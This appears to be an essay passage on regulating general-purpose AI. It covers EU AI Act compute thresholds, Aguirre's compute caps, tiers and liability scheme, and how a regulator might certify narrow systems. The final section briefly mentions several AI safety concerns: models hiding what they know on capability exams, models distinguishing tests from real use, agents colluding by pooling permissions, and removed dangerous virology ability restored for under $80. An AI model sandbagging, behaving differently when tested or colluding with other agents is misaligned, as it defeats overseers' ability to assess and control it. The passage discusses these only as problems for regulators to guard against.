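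According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic calculations with decimal numbers) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. An earlier working paper had suggested 10<sup>22</sup>, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's guide that compares the two versions. The Commission's experts looked at eight example models, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes as having 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and requiring between 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models that had reached the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold,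 with another 126 possible cases.

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so each needed roughly

6 × (6.9 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (5.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

Those models were trained on text about almost everything except dangerous biology, yet they are well below the final threshold. They would have exceeded the earlier one.

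The Commission treats the threshold as a guide, so a smaller model can still count as general-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks well. Freshfields, another law firm, points out that a model that can only transcribe speech or enlarge images doesn't count, however much computing it used. In doubtful cases, officials therefore still have to judge how many distinct tasks a model can do, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

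The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a "systemic risk", because its abilities probably match those of the most advanced models. Its provider must test it for such risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

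A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training computation. A hospital that trains a general model a little further on its own drug records therefore doesn't take on those duties. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much an adaptation changes a model's dangers. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, spent less than $80 to restore their protein models' lost ability with viruses.

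Most of the duties for ordinary general-purpose models concern documentation and copyright. They help a company that buys a model understand it, but they don't require anyone to make a model narrower. Aguirre criticises the Act for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. In *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) object that the Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, and compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom to operate on eyes than an eye surgeon. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because many of the Act's strictest rules depend on what a system is used for, and a general model can fall under them when a hospital uses it for the same job as a specialised one.

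The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing them with fines. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Why a protein predictor can count as general-purpose

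The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, Evo 2 and some other biological models as general-purpose AI, alongside chatbots and image generators, because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks. A model that learned to predict protein structures can also help predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design ring-shaped protein fragments called cyclic peptides. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* observes, however, that a scientist can't use prediction alone to decide which question to ask or which experiment would settle it.

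AlphaFold 3 does many tasks with knowledge of one domain and has almost no power to act, so calling it general-purpose would be misleading in a discussion of loss of control. The label is reasonable in a report that covers biological risks, since a system useful for many jobs in biology may also be useful for harmful ones.

Other classifications differ. Aguirre lists AlphaFold and image generators as not general, because he requires a general system to have a wide scope, abilities nobody deliberately trained and a significant capacity to learn new tasks. The EU's test normally counts large text-to-image models as general-purpose, but not a model that produces only molecular structures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts self-driving cars as narrow, even though some now contain a model derived from Gemini. A company could truthfully describe the same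 product as narrow under one document and general-purpose under another.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain why counting uses doesn't resolve this. If a social network uses a language model to translate messages, the model's use might be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word", and the model looks more or less general depending on the description. They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to do. That suits software with a fixed menu of functions but works badly for a chatbot, where people can type almost any request into a single text box.

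### Aguirre's compute caps and liability rules

Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing behind the most powerful systems and to make their developers pay for harm. He would start by banning any model whose training took more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or that runs at more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. No existing model had reached the training cap when he proposed it in March 2025. Developers would have to report the computing totals of any model that reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in training or runs at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second.

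Below the caps, the rules would depend on how many of his three properties a system has to a high degree:

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
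| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Over either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

By his examples, AlphaFold (intelligent) and GPT-4 (general) both belong in tier 1. Expert virology systems would go in a higher tier under the exception he makes for them. The leading agents of late 2026 would probably belong in tier 3, because they work for long periods with little supervision and do expert work in many fields.

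Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face *strict* liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and the companies would then divide it among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A system would count as narrow if its developer designed and trained it for a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks. That definition would cover GraphCast but probably not a drug-ordering assistant built on a general model.

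The caps are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and they don't address the dangers of narrow systems. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, so someone could train a very capable biological model without coming near any limit.

Aguirre's enforcement plan relies on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. They could build chips that stop working unless someone renews a licence, or that connect only to chips on an approved list. Stations could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a station's message within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of it.

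He acknowledges that this would get harder. Chips become cheaper, so smaller groups can afford a large computation, and better methods need less of it. One study he cites found that the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models followed the same trend, then after five years a developer could match a system trained at the cap with about

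10<sup>27</sup> / 2.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

which is where his reporting requirement begins. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and more and more ordinary computing would fall under it.

Competition may be a bigger obstacle than technology. A developer can move to a country without such limits, and a country that stops may fear that its rivals won't. Bengio and colleagues think global coordination is the only way out of such a race. Aguirre wants the United States and China each to decide against superintelligence for their own reasons, then verify each other's restraint through the chips. He admits the record of preventing major powers from building a technology they strongly want "isn't great". A single country could adopt the liability rules first, but its developers would then compete with foreign developers who don't face those costs.

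Small companies might also struggle to pay for safety cases. Aguirre would let a developer claim the exemption for small models with only credible estimates of the computing used. But when a company distils a small model from a large one, he counts the computing for both. A startup that distilled a cheap scan reader from a very large model could lose the exemption and would then have to prove that its product was narrow.

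As of December 2026, no major government appears to have adopted his caps or his liability scheme. A 2023 US executive order would have required developers to register training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but the government had rescinded it by the time he wrote. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

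### What a regulator would have to measure

Suppose a regulator offered hospitals a certificate for narrow ordering systems. To certify that the *task* is narrow, the regulator would need a written list of the system's intended uses, with examples of right and wrong answers. It would also have to test requests outside the list, including attempts by skilled people to get the system to ignore its instructions. A general model with a purchasing screen might pass the ordinary tests and fail these. Relins and Birks would go further and treat a whole system as general-purpose if a general model performs any step in it, even extracting names from a form. Their rule is simple to apply once the developer discloses the system's components, but it would exclude many products whose general model has very little influence on the result.

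Narrow *knowledge* is harder to certify. A low score on a virology exam may mean only that the model is refusing or hiding what it knows, and the International AI Safety Report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A developer's records of filtered training data would help, but the regulator should also test the model after giving it relevant documents, and again after training it further on the missing subject. It would be useful for the certificate to state how much restoring the knowledge would cost, because a model that someone can retrain for $80 deserves a different rating from one that would take millions of dollars. To certify knowledge of how an environment behaves, a regulator with a good simulator could also use Lu and colleagues' method, which certifies one transition at a time.

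For *permitted actions*, the regulator could start with a list of every tool, password, spending limit and place where the system can store notes. Inspectors would check that software enforces each limit and try to break it. They would also have to record which people and programs act on the system's outputs, because an agent that can only send messages may control a lot through their recipients. To guard against collusion, they would need to add up the permissions of all the agents that can communicate with each other, including suppliers' agents. The hospital can change those permissions in an afternoon by connecting the agent to one more supplier's website, so the certificate would have to lapse whenever the permissions change.
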